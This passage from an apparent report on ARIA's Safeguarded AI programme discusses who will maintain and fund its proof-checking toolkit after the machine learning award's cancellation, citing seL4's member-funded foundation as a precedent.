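Under the timetable in ARIA's 2025 call, the organisation that won the machine learning award would approve the requirements for the software in May 2026, then receive the code from the Backend and Interfaces teams when they finished in August or September 2027. ARIA also asked applicants how they would fund themselves after the programme ended. The cancellation therefore removed the toolkit's future maintainer as well as one of its main users.

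Ammann now treats upkeep as an open question, including maintenance, documentation, standards, governance and a community of contributors. The permissive licences let anyone maintain the code but provide no funding for that work.

Proof software needs more maintenance than most, because people rely on its old results. Suppose someone finds a mistake in the checker in 2029, when a database holds 10,000 certificates. Somebody has to correct the checker and rerun it on every certificate, which takes a single machine about a week at one minute each. Deciding what to do about the certificates that fail could take much longer, since some may belong to systems already in use. And if operators approve a dispatcher for limited periods, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, they will need working software for as long as the dispatcher runs the grid.

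Some parts of the toolkit already have organisations likely to maintain them. Topos was developing CatColab before ARIA's call for the Backend, and HASH is a company with its own reasons to maintain Petrinaut. The shared parts are more at risk, especially the reference language and the links between different teams' tools, because no single organisation depends on all of them. The developers of seL4 set up a member-funded foundation in 2020 to deal with a similar problem. That works when companies already use the software in their products, but the toolkit may not have such users by the end of 2027.
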